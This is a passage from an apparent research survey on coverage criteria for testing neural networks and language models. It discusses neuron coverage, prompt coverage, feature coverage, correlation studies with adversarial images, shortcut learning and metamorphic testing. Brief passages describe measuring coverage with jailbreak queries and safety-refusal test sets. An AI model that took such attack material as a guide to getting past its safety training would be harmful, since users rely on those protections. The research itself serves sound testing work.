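Ren and colleagues found similar patterns in models with 110 million, 220 million and 7 billion parameters, so the results don't seem to depend on size within that range. But the largest of these models dates from 2023 and is small by today's standards, and the pattern may not hold in much larger ones. The inputs were also short, at most 128 or 256 tokens. Averaging over a long document or conversation would dilute the effect of a decisive word far more.

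Results may differ when researchers measure something other than an average. In *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) recorded activations only at the last token of each query. They found that queries designed to defeat a model's safety training raised neuron coverage in the attention layers about five times as much as paraphrases did. Those queries were also worded unusually, so novelty may explain part of the gap. *LeCov* (2024) applies k-multisection coverage to statistics of each attention head's output and adds criteria based on the model's uncertainty. Ren and colleagues recommend that future criteria include the attention queries, keys and values they left out.

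### Relevance defined by example

Other researchers have tried to define in advance what the tests should vary. *RACC* does this for safety tests, in which a relevant test is a request that the model ought to refuse. The method records the model's internal state on 100 examples of such requests and uses principal component analysis to find the 64 directions in which these states vary most. It then scores a test x along each direction v_j:

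f_j(x) = v_jᵀ(h(x) − μ)

Here h(x) is the model's internal state on x, and μ is the average state over the examples. The simplest of six criteria measures the share of directions in which at least one test exceeds a threshold.

The experiment compares relevant and irrelevant additions of equal size. Adding more requests from the same safety benchmark raised RACC scores by about 5.8% on average, while adding ordinary, harmless requests raised them by 0.76%. Scores on five older criteria, including neuron coverage and NLC, rose by about 8.7% for the relevant requests and 21.6% for the harmless ones, so a tester using those criteria would have preferred the harmless requests.

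This separation is much clearer than the one importance-driven coverage achieved with noisy images, but the design favours RACC because the examples that define its directions come from the same benchmark as the relevant tests. RACC's directions also capture whatever varies most among those examples, which could include length or style as well as the kind of harm.

### Coverage of a prompt's requirements

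*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, July 2026) uses a language model to judge tests of a program that a language model has written. The criterion counts how many of the requirements in the prompt for the program the tests check.

One of their examples is a prompt for a function that takes two integers, n and m, and returns the rounded average of the integers from n to m in binary, or −1 if n is greater than m. Suppose the generated program omits the last rule. Two ordinary tests execute every line, so statement coverage is 100%. A third test with n = 7 and m = 5 reveals the fault. It raises prompt coverage, because no earlier test checked that requirement, but not statement coverage, because it reaches no new line.

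To link tests to requirements, the method first splits the prompt into sentences. It asks a language model whether a test T follows from the full set of requirements R, and measures the model's surprise, H(T | R), which is high when the model gives "yes" a low probability. It then repeats the question while increasing the weight of one requirement's words in the attention calculation, towards a target of a tenth of the total. Requirement i is covered if

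H(T | R with i emphasised) − H(T | R) < τ

The threshold τ is zero or slightly negative, to allow for random variation. A test therefore covers a requirement if emphasising that requirement makes the test less surprising. The score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

In this method, relevance means relevance to the task described in the prompt. In the example, a hundred more ordinary pairs of numbers would not raise the score, however different they were. But the criterion also does not count variation within a requirement, such as the use of very large numbers, which might reveal a separate fault.

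Tambon and colleagues tested the criterion on two collections of Python programming problems. Among test sets of the same size, those with higher prompt coverage were more likely to detect a faulty program. For sets of three tests, the chance of detection was higher with full coverage than with none by 39 or 15 percentage points on the first collection, depending on which model computed the coverage, and by 7 or 9 points on the second. They did not directly check whether people would link the same tests to the same requirements.

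They also asked another language model to write extra tests, showing it either the untested requirements or the untested lines of the faulty program. Tests written from the requirements detected 48.9% of faults in the first collection and 57.4% in the second, compared with 18.2% and 23.5% for tests written from the lines.

Part of this gap probably comes from what the test writer saw. In the first collection, tests written from the code made 61.4% of the faulty programs behave differently from correct ones. But detecting a fault requires a test to fail on the faulty program and pass on a correct one, and most of these tests did not. A writer who sees faulty code may well copy its mistakes into the expected answers. A fairer comparison would give both writers the same prompt and code and change only which parts are marked as untested.

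### Coverage of features that a person can interpret

*Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) ties coverage to meaning in a different way. It aims to create varied training data, but its coverage score could also apply to a test set. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of features while using only a few at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a recognisable pattern in the text. The autoencoder has 65,536 features.

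For each text, they take a feature's highest activation on any token, whereas Ren and colleagues take an average over tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "not" would therefore still register. The coverage score is

FAC = |F(Q)| / |F(P)|

where F(P) is the set of task-relevant features that appear in a large reference collection, and F(Q) is the set that appears in the data under assessment.

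Another language model, GPT-4o mini, identifies the task-relevant features. It summarises what the ten passages that most strongly activate each feature have in common, then rates the feature's relevance using guidelines written by people. When the task was detecting toxic messages, it labelled a feature that responds to questions about robbery as relevant and one that responds to the word "According" as irrelevant.

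Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between this coverage and how well a model trained on the data detected toxic messages. Word-based and other common measures of diversity correlated only weakly with improvement. They also fixed the number of new training examples at 200 and varied the share of missing features that the examples covered. Performance rose with that share, so the benefit did not come only from adding more data. But these results are about training, and data that is good for training a model may not be good for finding its errors.

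The score also leaves out features that people consider irrelevant but the model uses. If a toxicity detector had learned to treat "According" as a sign of a harmless message, a tester would want to vary that word, but doing so would not raise the score.

The list of features also depends on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) shows that larger autoencoders may learn narrower, composite concepts instead of just adding those that smaller ones missed. Two testers using autoencoders of different sizes could therefore get different scores for the same texts on the same model. Li and colleagues also take features from only one layer, which they acknowledge may be too little for complex reasoning that depends on many layers interacting.

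## Do higher scores go with more faults found or sturdier models?

If a coverage criterion measures variation that affects a network's decisions, higher-scoring test sets should reveal more errors than lower-scoring sets of the same size. Several groups checked this between 2019 and 2023, mostly on image models. A positive result would not prove that a criterion measures decision-relevant diversity. For example, if the errors come from distorted images, a criterion that responds to distortion will appear to track errors. A negative result is more informative, because a score unrelated to errors is unlikely to reflect the variation that causes them.

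### Why coverage helps with ordinary programs

*Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why coverage works for ordinary software. Inputs that run the same part of a program tend to succeed or fail together, so a tester can skip duplicates. Reaching a high score also requires testing rarely used parts of the program, which may contain rare errors.

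They connect this to a standard result in statistics. Let H be 1 if the program handles an input correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let Z be the part of the program that the input runs. Then

Var(H) = E[Var(H | Z)] + Var(E[H | Z])

The first term is the average variation in correctness within a part, and the second is the variation between parts. If each part succeeds or fails as a whole, the first term is zero and one test per part is enough.

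But inputs that activate the same neurons can still be classified differently. In the version of the cow-and-camel network that relies on the background, y = 2·n1 + n2. If a neuron counts as active above 0.5, a camel at (0.2, 0.55) and a camel at (0.2, 0.9) both activate n2 but not n1. The network classifies the first correctly, with y = 0.95, and calls the second a cow, with y = 1.3. Once a tester has run the first camel, the second adds no coverage, even though only the second reveals the error.

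The natural defence of criteria that count combinations of neurons is that dividing activations more finely would make each part more uniform. But Li and colleagues point out that a finer division also makes it harder for a small set of tests to represent all the parts.

Adversarial examples make the problem worse. Another 2019 paper by members of the same group, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that these criteria can't distinguish adversarial inputs from ordinary ones. According to Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, it found that adversarial examples occur throughout the space the criteria divide up. If so, correctly classifying one image in a region is little evidence that the network will classify the others there correctly, and a test that reaches a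 new region is no more likely to reveal an error than one that doesn't.

### Coverage and the share of adversarial inputs

Many early experiments added adversarial images to a test set and reported that coverage rose. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, ran the control that those experiments lacked. They started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, which gave 58.53% k-multisection coverage on the ResNet-20 network. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%.

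For the main study, they built test sets of 100, 500 or 1,000 inputs and chose the adversarial share of each set at random. They created 500 sets of each size for every combination of network and attack, then computed the Spearman correlation between coverage and the adversarial share. This correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if the set with more adversarial inputs always has higher coverage, −1 if it always has lower coverage, and near 0 if the two rankings have no consistent relation.

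The study covered nine combinations of network and data set, including two steering networks and a speech recogniser. The table shows some of the results for sets of 1,000. "C&W" is an attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that will fool the network.

| Network and data | Alteration | Neuron coverage | k-multisection | Strong activation | Likelihood-based surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
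| LeNet-5, digits | C&W | −0.10 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | C&W | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-100 | C&W | 0.06 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.16 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | C&W | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Dave-2, driving | Blocked patches | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Dave-2, driving | Lighting | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.96 |
| DeepSpeech, spoken words | Audio attack | −0.79 | −0.51 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

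Across all 29 combinations of network and attack, k-multisection coverage had a correlation of at least 0.4 in one case and a significant negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage was the best of the five structural criteria, but it reached 0.4 in only five cases.

In the two rows for Dave-2, strong activation coverage rises with the share of images that have blocked patches and falls with the share that have altered lighting, so the score depends on the kind of change made to the images. The size of the change matters too. On ResNet-20, the correlation was 0.14 for C&W but 0.72 for FGSM, a cruder attack that doesn't minimize its changes. Chen and colleagues suggest that FGSM produces images further from ordinary ones, which more easily push neurons past their usual range.

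They also tried sign-sign coverage, the one early criterion that takes some account of a neuron's effects. It requires a change in one neuron to coincide with a change in a neuron of the next layer. Computing it takes so long that they used only one network (VGG-16 on CIFAR-10), one attack (C&W) and 200 sets of 1,000 images. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial images tended to score lower. This is disappointing, but results from one network and one attack can't show how general the pattern is.

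Likelihood-based surprise coverage did much better. It had at least a moderate correlation on five of the nine pairs, but almost none on ImageNet and a negative one on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures partly to the networks' low accuracy on these harder data sets. The method compares each input with training data from the class the network predicts, and that class is often wrong.

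The good results also depended on the upper limit of the surprise range, which Chen and colleagues had set at the highest surprise of any test input. When they lowered the limit to exclude roughly the most surprising tenth of inputs, the correlation fell from 0.91 to −0.21 on LeNet-5 with C&W and from 0.68 to −0.86 on ResNet-20. The criterion had apparently been responding mainly to a few extremely unusual inputs, which the limit is meant to exclude.

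The design may make the structural criteria look worse than they are. A set of half ordinary and half adversarial inputs could well be more varied than a set of either kind alone. A criterion that measured variety perfectly would then score highest in the middle of the range, and a Spearman correlation, which detects only steady rises and falls, could be near zero.

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in a second comparison, which used only ordinary inputs. They correlated each set's coverage with the share of inputs the network got wrong. Of 61 correlations, 45 were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. They attribute this to ordinary errors being too rare for the sets to differ much. That is certainly true of LeNet-5, which gets about 13 digits in 1,000 wrong, give or take four. Errors are common for VGG-19, which gets about 350 ImageNet photographs in 1,000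 wrong, but random sets of 1,000 still vary by only about 15 errors either way. Random sets also have similar variety, so this comparison could detect only a strong relationship.

### Raising neuron coverage on purpose

Instead of comparing random sets, a researcher can push coverage up deliberately and see what happens to the tests. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, did this by adding a term to two standard attacks. For an image x with label y, the extended C&W attack looks for the change δ that minimizes

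c·L(h(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖ + λ·Σ_l div(out_l(x + δ), U)

The first term pushes the network h towards a wrong answer, and the second keeps the change small. In the third, div measures how far out_l, the list of activations in layer l, is from a uniform distribution U. Minimizing this term evens out the activations in a layer, so more neurons pass the threshold. The weight λ sets how much this term counts relative to the other two.

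Using eight networks for digits, CIFAR-10 and driving, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They measured three properties of each set:

- the share of images that fooled the network
- how natural the images looked, according to two standard scores
- how evenly the network's answers were spread over the possible classes

They correlated each property with neuron coverage in 64 ways, and counted a correlation as strong if it was at least 0.7.

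| Property | Strong and positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural appearance | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher neuron coverage leads to fewer defects, less natural inputs and more biased predictions, but the evidence on defects is weaker than this suggests. About two thirds of the 33 negative correlations are weaker than 0.3, and the averages for each attack and threshold are mostly close to zero. On ResNet56, five of the eight correlations with errors found were between 0.5 and 0.6, a fairly clear positive relationship that the 0.7 cut-off excludes. The figures fit better with coverage having no consistent relation to errors than with coverage doing harm. Harel-Canada and colleagues also caution that their result concerns correlation rather than causation.

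Part of the negative relationship may also come from the method, because an attack that has to even out activations has less freedom to fool the network. Its average success rate fell from 65% with λ at 0 to 53% at 1 and 35% at 100,000. DeepXplore's coverage term had the same effect on a smaller scale.

More importantly, the added term rewards each image for activating the neurons in a layer equally, not for differing from other images. A set in which every image did so would have little variety. In the cow-and-camel network, the term is zero for a camel in the desert at (0.2, 0.2) and for a cow in a pasture at (0.9, 0.9), because the two neurons are equally active. It is about 0.22 for a camel in a pasture at (0.2, 0.9), if the activations are first rescaled to add up to 1. The method would therefore avoid the one scene that exposes the network's reliance on the background.

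Harel-Canada and colleagues found that some classes naturally activate more neurons than others, and that raising coverage pushed the model's answers towards those classes. Every test set started with equal numbers of images from each class, so any unevenness in the answers came from the alterations to the images. This result bears most directly on decision-relevant diversity, because a tester who maximizes neuron coverage can end up testing a narrower range of decisions.

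### Errors grouped into faults

Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted faults instead of single errors, using only ordinary, non-adversarial images. For each misclassified training and test image, they combined 512 features from VGG-16 with the correct and predicted classes. They reduced these lists to fewer dimensions and grouped images that lay close together, leaving out isolated ones. This produced 187 clusters for a 12-layer CIFAR-10 classifier.

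To check whether the clusters correspond to causes, they retrained the classifier for each of the ten largest clusters, adding 85% of that cluster's images to the training data. The retrained networks correctly classified 66.6% of the remaining images in the same cluster and 27.7% of the images in other clusters. For ResNet20, the figures were 69% and 29.8%. The difference is good evidence that errors in a cluster tend to share a cause, but the improvement on other clusters suggests that the clusters don't separate the causes cleanly.

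The main experiment used 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for each of six combinations of network and data. That gave 30 comparisons for each measure. The table counts those in which the link between higher scores and more faults was statistically significant.

| Measure | Significant positive correlations, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of image features | 10 |
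| k-multisection neuron coverage | 5 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

Of 210 correlations between the seven coverage criteria and faults, 18 were positive and significant. Chance alone would produce about five, so coverage may be related to faults, but far too weakly to guide a tester. Coverage was also barely related to geometric diversity, with only 13 of 175 correlations positive and significant.

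Geometric diversity was clearly the most successful measure, but it too was only weakly related to faults. Most of its correlations were between 0.25 and 0.4, so many of the more diverse sets contained fewer faults than less diverse ones. With 60 test sets, chance should shift a correlation of this size by about 0.12 in either direction, but the values for the two digit classifiers, the clothing classifier and the 12-layer network vary by only about 0.04. They are surprisingly consistent, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

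Another reason for caution is that VGG-16 supplied the features both for measuring diversity and for grouping errors into faults. A set that is spread widely over these features tends to reach more clusters of any kind. Aghababaeyan and colleagues recognised a version of this problem, so they clustered all the test images, including correctly classified ones, and checked whether sets that reached more of these clusters also contained more faults. They found no such relationship in any of eight comparisons. This makes it less likely that the shared features explain the link between diversity and faults, but doesn't rule it out, because counting the clusters reached is a cruder way to measure spread than geometric diversity. Defining faults with features from an unrelated network would be a better check.

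In preliminary experiments, neither geometric diversity nor coverage correlated with the plain share of errors. Aghababaeyan and colleagues say repeated errors obscured the relationship. This explanation is reasonable, since diversity should affect how different the errors are more than how many there are. But it means the case for geometric diversity depends entirely on how they counted faults.

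### Retraining and robustness

Developers usually respond to errors by retraining the network with the failed tests added to its training data. Fixing a bug in ordinary software removes it, but Dong and colleagues point out that retraining is not guaranteed to remove the errors, because the retrained network may behave quite differently from the old one.

They examined whether coverage correlates with robustness, meaning resistance to small changes in the input. They trained 25 networks on digits or CIFAR-10, attacked each with three methods and retrained it separately on each method's successful adversarial images. This gave 100 networks, including the originals. One of their measures of robustness, the CLEVER score, estimates how large a change to an image must be before it can alter the network's answer.

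In one analysis, they scored all the networks with the same ordinary test images. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with the CLEVER robustness score, between −0.16 and −0.29. The only positive correlation between a coverage criterion and robustness was a weak one for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10. They take the negative correlations to mean that a network is less robust if its test set has higher neuron coverage. But every network had the same test images, so the differences in coverage came from the networks, and the analysis can't show whether better tests lead to sturdier networks.

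In the other analysis, Dong and colleagues compared how much the adversarial images raised the test set's coverage with how much retraining raised the network's robustness. They found no correlation for any criterion except top-k neuron coverage, which correlated negatively with the change in CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10.

This comes closer to the question, but some test sets grew much more than others because only successful adversarial images were added. For the digit networks, the success rate ranged from 25% to 94%, depending on the attack and the type of network. Coverage also played no part in choosing the images. The study shows that a rise in coverage doesn't predict how much retraining will help, but not what would happen if a developer had 1,000 candidate images and picked the 100 that raised coverage most.

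The 2018 retraining experiment with surprise coverage was closer to that design because it fixed the number of images, and its results moderately favoured a wider spread of surprise. The cluster experiment by Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggests why spread could help, since retraining on one group of errors corrected that group much more than the others. A developer who can retrain on only 100 images would therefore want them to represent many faults, but the coverage criteria in that study were poor at identifying such sets.

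### Whether faults are a fair yardstick

Supporters of coverage can object that these studies use different measures, each with its own problems. Adversarial success reflects relevance to the model rather than to the task. Ordinary errors are more realistic but often too rare to reveal a correlation. Fault counts depend on the clustering method.

The choice of yardstick does matter. On LeNet-5 digit classifiers, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.91 between likelihood-based surprise coverage and the share of adversarial images. Aghababaeyan and colleagues found a significant correlation between the same criterion and faults among ordinary images at only one of five test set sizes. Testers worried about attacks would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about this criterion from those worried about everyday failures. The structural criteria, however, performed poorly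 by all three yardsticks, so the choice of yardstick can't explain their results.

A more basic objection is that nobody should expect coverage to equal fault detection. Chen and colleagues cite a 2014 study of Java programs by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found only a low to moderate correlation between code coverage and test effectiveness once the number of tests was fixed. Programmers still use code coverage because it shows them which lines no test has run, and they can read those lines and decide whether they matter. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making neuron coverage the goal of test generation, but they don't call it useless either.

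This defence works less well for networks. A programmer can usually see what an untested line is for, but a tester who learns that neuron 212 never exceeded 0.75 still doesn't know which photographs are missing. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) adds that a high score may only mean that the test set shares the training set's biases. If both sets contain only camels in deserts and cows in pastures, the cows alone bring neuron coverage in the two-neuron network to 100%, even though no test shows a camel in a pasture.

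Li and colleagues look inside a network to estimate its accuracy rather than to find faults. They argue that its performance is statistical, so a few wrong answers are normal and a single error is of little use for debugging. Before adopting a scan classifier, a hospital needs to know how accurate it will be on its own patients, but labelling scans may require biopsies. Their method divides the range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into equal sections, much as k-multisection coverage does. It then picks a small sample whose activations are spread over the sections in about the same proportions as in the full collection of unlabelled data, whereas k-multisection coverage only counts the sections reached. The method needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate accuracy equally well. Activations therefore contain information about correctness, and counting each section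 once seems to discard much of it.

None of these correlation studies included importance-driven coverage, neuron path coverage or causality-aware coverage, the criteria that try to count only what drives the decision. The best evidence for these criteria at a fixed test set size is still the 2022 experiment in which neuron path coverage rose with the share of misclassified images. Repeating the comparison by Aghababaeyan and colleagues with these criteria would show whether the criteria also find more faults.

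## Relevant to the model or relevant to the task: memorisation and spurious similarity

A network can pass its tests without having learned its task. It may have memorised individual training examples, or it may use a shortcut, a rule based on a spurious feature that happens to work on the available data. For example, if almost every cow in the data stands in a pasture, the network may identify cows by the pasture. Gerasimou and colleagues argue that if a coverage criterion gives higher scores to test sets that vary in meaning, testers can use it to evaluate whether a network learned meaningful features or memorised examples and learned irrelevant features.

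They did not test this claim. A test would need at least two networks for the same task, one of them known to memorise or use a shortcut, and would have to show that the criterion helps a tester tell them apart. Their five networks were trained in the ordinary way, and nobody examined what the networks had memorised. Their experiment with noisy pixels tested relevance to the model, whereas the claim concerns relevance to the task. The two largely coincide in a network that has learned its task, but they differ in one that hasn't, which is the kind of network the claim is about.

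### A network that looks only at the background

The cow-and-camel network can be changed to use a pure shortcut, classifying the animal by background alone. Neuron n1 still copies the animal's shape s and n2 still copies the background b, but the output is now y = 2·n2. The training photographs show only camels in deserts and cows in pastures, so the network classifies all of them correctly. Relevance propagation attributes the whole output to n2. With one important neuron (m = 1), importance-driven coverage therefore counts only the two clusters of n2, centred at 0.2 and 0.9.

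The table starts from a test set that contains one camel in the desert, at (0.2, 0.2), and shows the effect of adding one more scene. The threshold for neuron coverage is 0.5.

| Scene added | y | Answer | Neuron coverage | Importance-driven coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | camel (right) | 0/2 | 1/2 |
| Cow in a pasture (0.9, 0.9) | 1.8 | cow (right) | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| Camel in a pasture (0.2, 0.9) | 1.8 | cow (wrong) | 1/2 | 2/2 |
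| Cow in the desert (0.9, 0.2) | 0.4 | camel (wrong) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The camel in the desert and the cow in a pasture together reach full coverage under both criteria, and the network gets both right. A network that has learned the task, with y = 2·n1, would have the same coverage and accuracy on these two scenes, so neither measure distinguishes the two networks.

A camel in a pasture and a cow in the desert would each expose the shortcut. If the tester starts with a camel in the desert, adding the camel in a pasture increases importance-driven coverage because the background is new. Adding the cow in the desert does not, even though the correct answer changes. If the tester starts with a cow in a pasture, only the cow in the desert increases coverage. Once the test set contains both familiar scenes, neither of the images that would expose the shortcut increases coverage under either criterion,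 so a tester who relied on coverage would stop without adding them.

Raising m to 2 would help, because the criterion would then count four combinations. The familiar scenes cover two of them, and the revealing scenes would cover the other two. But n1 has a total relevance of zero, so the method gives the tester no reason to include it. Importance-driven coverage leaves out the animal's shape because the network ignores it, even though ignoring the shape is the fault the tester needs to find.

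### How a shortcut and memorisation work together

Memorisation and shortcuts sound like separate failings, but Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, show how one can prop up the other. They use an artificial problem modelled on cows and camels, in which each input has three parts:

- an animal feature that depends only on the correct answer y, which is −1 or +1
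- a background feature that depends only on a, which equals y with probability ρ and −y otherwise
- random noise peculiar to each example, like a scratch on one photograph

In the training data ρ is 0.9, so the background usually matches the animal. In the test data ρ is 0.5, so the background carries no information about the answer. The background feature is also scaled up so that the network learns it faster than it learns the animal feature.

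Without noise, the model first learns to use the background, which gets 90% of the examples right. The remaining errors then force it to use the animal, and it ends up working well on new data. With noise, the model can instead remove those errors by fitting each exception through its own scratches, which leaves no errors to push it towards using the animal.

For a linear model, Bayat and colleagues prove this as the training set grows and the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero. If ŷ is the model's answer and the noise has enough dimensions, then

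P(ŷ = y) → 1 on training examples, and P(ŷ = a) → 1 on new ones.

The model classifies every training photograph correctly, but it classifies every new photograph by its background. It would score about 90% on new photographs with the same mix of backgrounds as the training set, and 50% on photographs in which animals and backgrounds are unrelated. This is an extreme case, because large networks are not linear models and usually learn something about the animal too.

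Memorisation by itself may do little damage. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes memorising mislabelled examples as benign compared with learning spurious correlations, which can cause large drops in performance when the data change. In the theorem, the harm comes from combining the two, because memorisation removes the errors that would have corrected the model's reliance on the spurious correlation.

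The same thing can happen in the small network. Suppose it gains a neuron n3 that outputs 1 for one training photograph of a camel in a pasture, at (0.2, 0.9), and 0 for every other input, and that y = 2·n2 − 2·n3. The memorised photograph gives y = −0.2 and the right answer, while any other camel in that pasture gives 1.8 and the answer "cow". Importance-driven coverage would rank n3 last because its total relevance is −2. Neuron coverage would list n3 as uncovered, but no new photograph could cover it, and the tester couldn't tell why.

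In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons like n3 in a real network. They trained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which about 95% of the training images show a land bird on land or a water bird on water. The exceptions are 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. The researchers then switched off the one, two or three neurons to which the error on each group was most sensitive. Training accuracy changed by at most 2.15 percentage points for the matched groups, but by up to 11.96 points for the exceptions.

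The contrast is less striking than it looks, because a shift of 11.96 points among 184 land birds on water is only 22 photographs. The network also originally classified only 48% of those birds correctly, compared with 97% of the matched ones, and answers already close to the decision boundary are easier to change. The better evidence is that switching off these neurons lowered accuracy on the exceptions in the training set but left accuracy on new exceptions fairly stable, as one would expect if the neurons stored particular photographs.

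You et al. then retrained networks to depend less on the most critical 0.01% of neurons. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose by 9 to 24 points across two types of network and two data sets. Their method also, as they acknowledge, gives more weight to difficult examples, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with memorisation.

Shortcuts seem to be less concentrated in a network than memorised exceptions. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that shortcut learning is spread across layers, with shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forgetting the valid one. If so, a criterion that examines only the last hidden layer, as importance-driven coverage usually does, will miss part of the problem.

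A third study, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026), looks for memorised examples by blurring every Waterbirds training photograph and recording which of the network's answers change. Around 70% of the answers changed for each group of exceptions, compared with 7.3% for land birds on land and 3.5% for water birds on water. Kumar's explanation is that a rule shared by thousands of photographs survives blurring, whereas a fit to one photograph's details does not. But blurring also removes the bird's details and leaves the background's colour, so a network that had learned to recognise birds and used the background only as a fallback would change its answers on the same photographs. The result comes from one data set and one training run.

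### Two ways a misleading score could do harm

A tester may trust a network because its test set scored well on coverage. Bayat and colleagues warn that memorisation can completely hide a network's failure and give "a false sense of reliability", and they mention networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-ray images that relied on whether the patient was standing or lying down. Their warning is about accuracy on training data, but the small network shows that full coverage can mislead in the same way, and the earlier experiments with noisy copies show that irrelevant variation can produce high coverage scores in practice. Nobody in these studies observed testers making decisions with coverage scores, so the evidence shows only that a high score could give false assurance.

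Accuracy on the worst-performing group, meaning the lowest accuracy over all combinations of class and background, is a more direct warning sign. For the shortcut network it is 0%. In Kumar's experiment, ordinary training gave 85.8% accuracy overall but 57.3% on water birds photographed on land. But someone has to identify the background as a possible problem and label it before this accuracy can be measured.

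Retraining could cause the other harm. If a developer uses coverage to choose additional training images, and the criterion rewards irrelevant variation, the new images may leave the shortcut in place or strengthen it. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training photographs show an animal in its usual surroundings. Adding 100 cows in new kinds of pasture raises the share of such photographs from 90% to 91%, while adding 100 correctly labelled camels in pastures lowers it to 82%. If the set already includes a camel in the desert, a cow in a pasture and a camel in a pasture would add equally to the shortcut network's importance-driven coverage, so the criterion would not help the developer choose the useful images.

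The closest evidence for this harm comes from research on selecting training data. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, examine scores that rank training examples by difficulty, mostly on the basis of the network's error. They argue that the spurious feature dominates these scores. In their analysis, α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the class, and β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and the valid feature. If

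β_s·(2α − 1) > β_c

then early in training the expected error is below log 2, the error of an even guess between two classes, on every matched example and above it on every exception, however easy or hard the animal itself is to recognise. With α at 0.95, as in Waterbirds, the background has to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. An ordinary bird can then get a higher difficulty score than an unusual one just because of what is behind it.

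Their comparison of images also supports this. They searched for similar pairs of images using internal features from a network trained on Waterbirds and from CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. In the pairs they show, the backgrounds match even where the birds are quite different. Geometric diversity also uses features from a separate network, so it may be just as sensitive to backgrounds.

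This is still an analogy, since Fazla and Hashemi did not test any coverage criteria, and a difficulty score that singles out exceptions could even be useful for retraining. When Kumar retrained the network with more weight on the photographs whose answers changed under blurring, accuracy on the worst group rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, close to the 85.8% reached with true group labels, even though only 37% of the photographs he had picked out were real exceptions. So irrelevant variation does not automatically spoil retraining; the result depends on whether the added or reweighted images break the link between the spurious feature and the class.

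### The case for varying what shouldn't matter

A criterion should not ignore task-irrelevant features altogether, because a tester who tries only a camel and a cow in the desert will not notice that the network with y = 2·n1 + n2 relies on the background.

Varying only irrelevant features is no safer, because a network that answers "camel" to every image will pass any test that only changes the background behind a camel. The fault shows up only when the test includes an image of something else, such as a cow.

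A tester therefore needs to vary both relevant and irrelevant features. The network's answer should change when a relevant feature changes the correct answer, and stay the same when an irrelevant feature changes. Coverage criteria usually count both kinds of change towards the same total, without specifying whether the answer should change. This seems a more basic limitation than their failure to distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones, because even a tester with a perfect list of relevant features would not know from it what should happen when they vary.

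### Blanking out the object or its background

Metamorphic testing supplies such expectations. It checks whether a program's outputs on related inputs have the expected relationship, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output for each input. For example, a program that computes sines should satisfy sin(π + x) = −sin(x) for every x.

In *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021) apply this idea to photographs that a network classifies correctly. They use existing annotations to locate the object and then make two checks.

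- Object blanked out: the network should change its answer or become less certain of it. For photographs with one label, certainty is the gap between the probability of the answer and that of the nearest alternative.
- Background blanked out: the network should give the same answer as before.

They fill the blanked area with black, grey and white in turn, and count a check as failed if at least two of the three versions fail. The table shows the failures as a percentage of each network's correct answers.

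| Networks and data | Object blanked out | Background blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| 18 networks, ImageNet, one label per photograph | 0.6 to 2.0 | 8.8 to 18.8 |
| 3 networks, COCO, several labels per photograph | 4.7 to 5.5 | 24.4 to 34.9 |

The higher rates on COCO when the background is blanked out are partly due to the scoring, since a network passes only if its whole set of labels stays the same.

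NASNetLarge, the most accurate of the 18 ImageNet networks, failed least often when the background was removed but most often when the object was removed. In 826 cases it gave the same answer without the object, with no less confidence. Higher accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that a network relies on the right part of the photograph. Different networks also failed on different photographs. Fewer than 3% of the photographs that caused any failure did so for all 18 networks, which suggests that the failures were due more to the networks than to the images.

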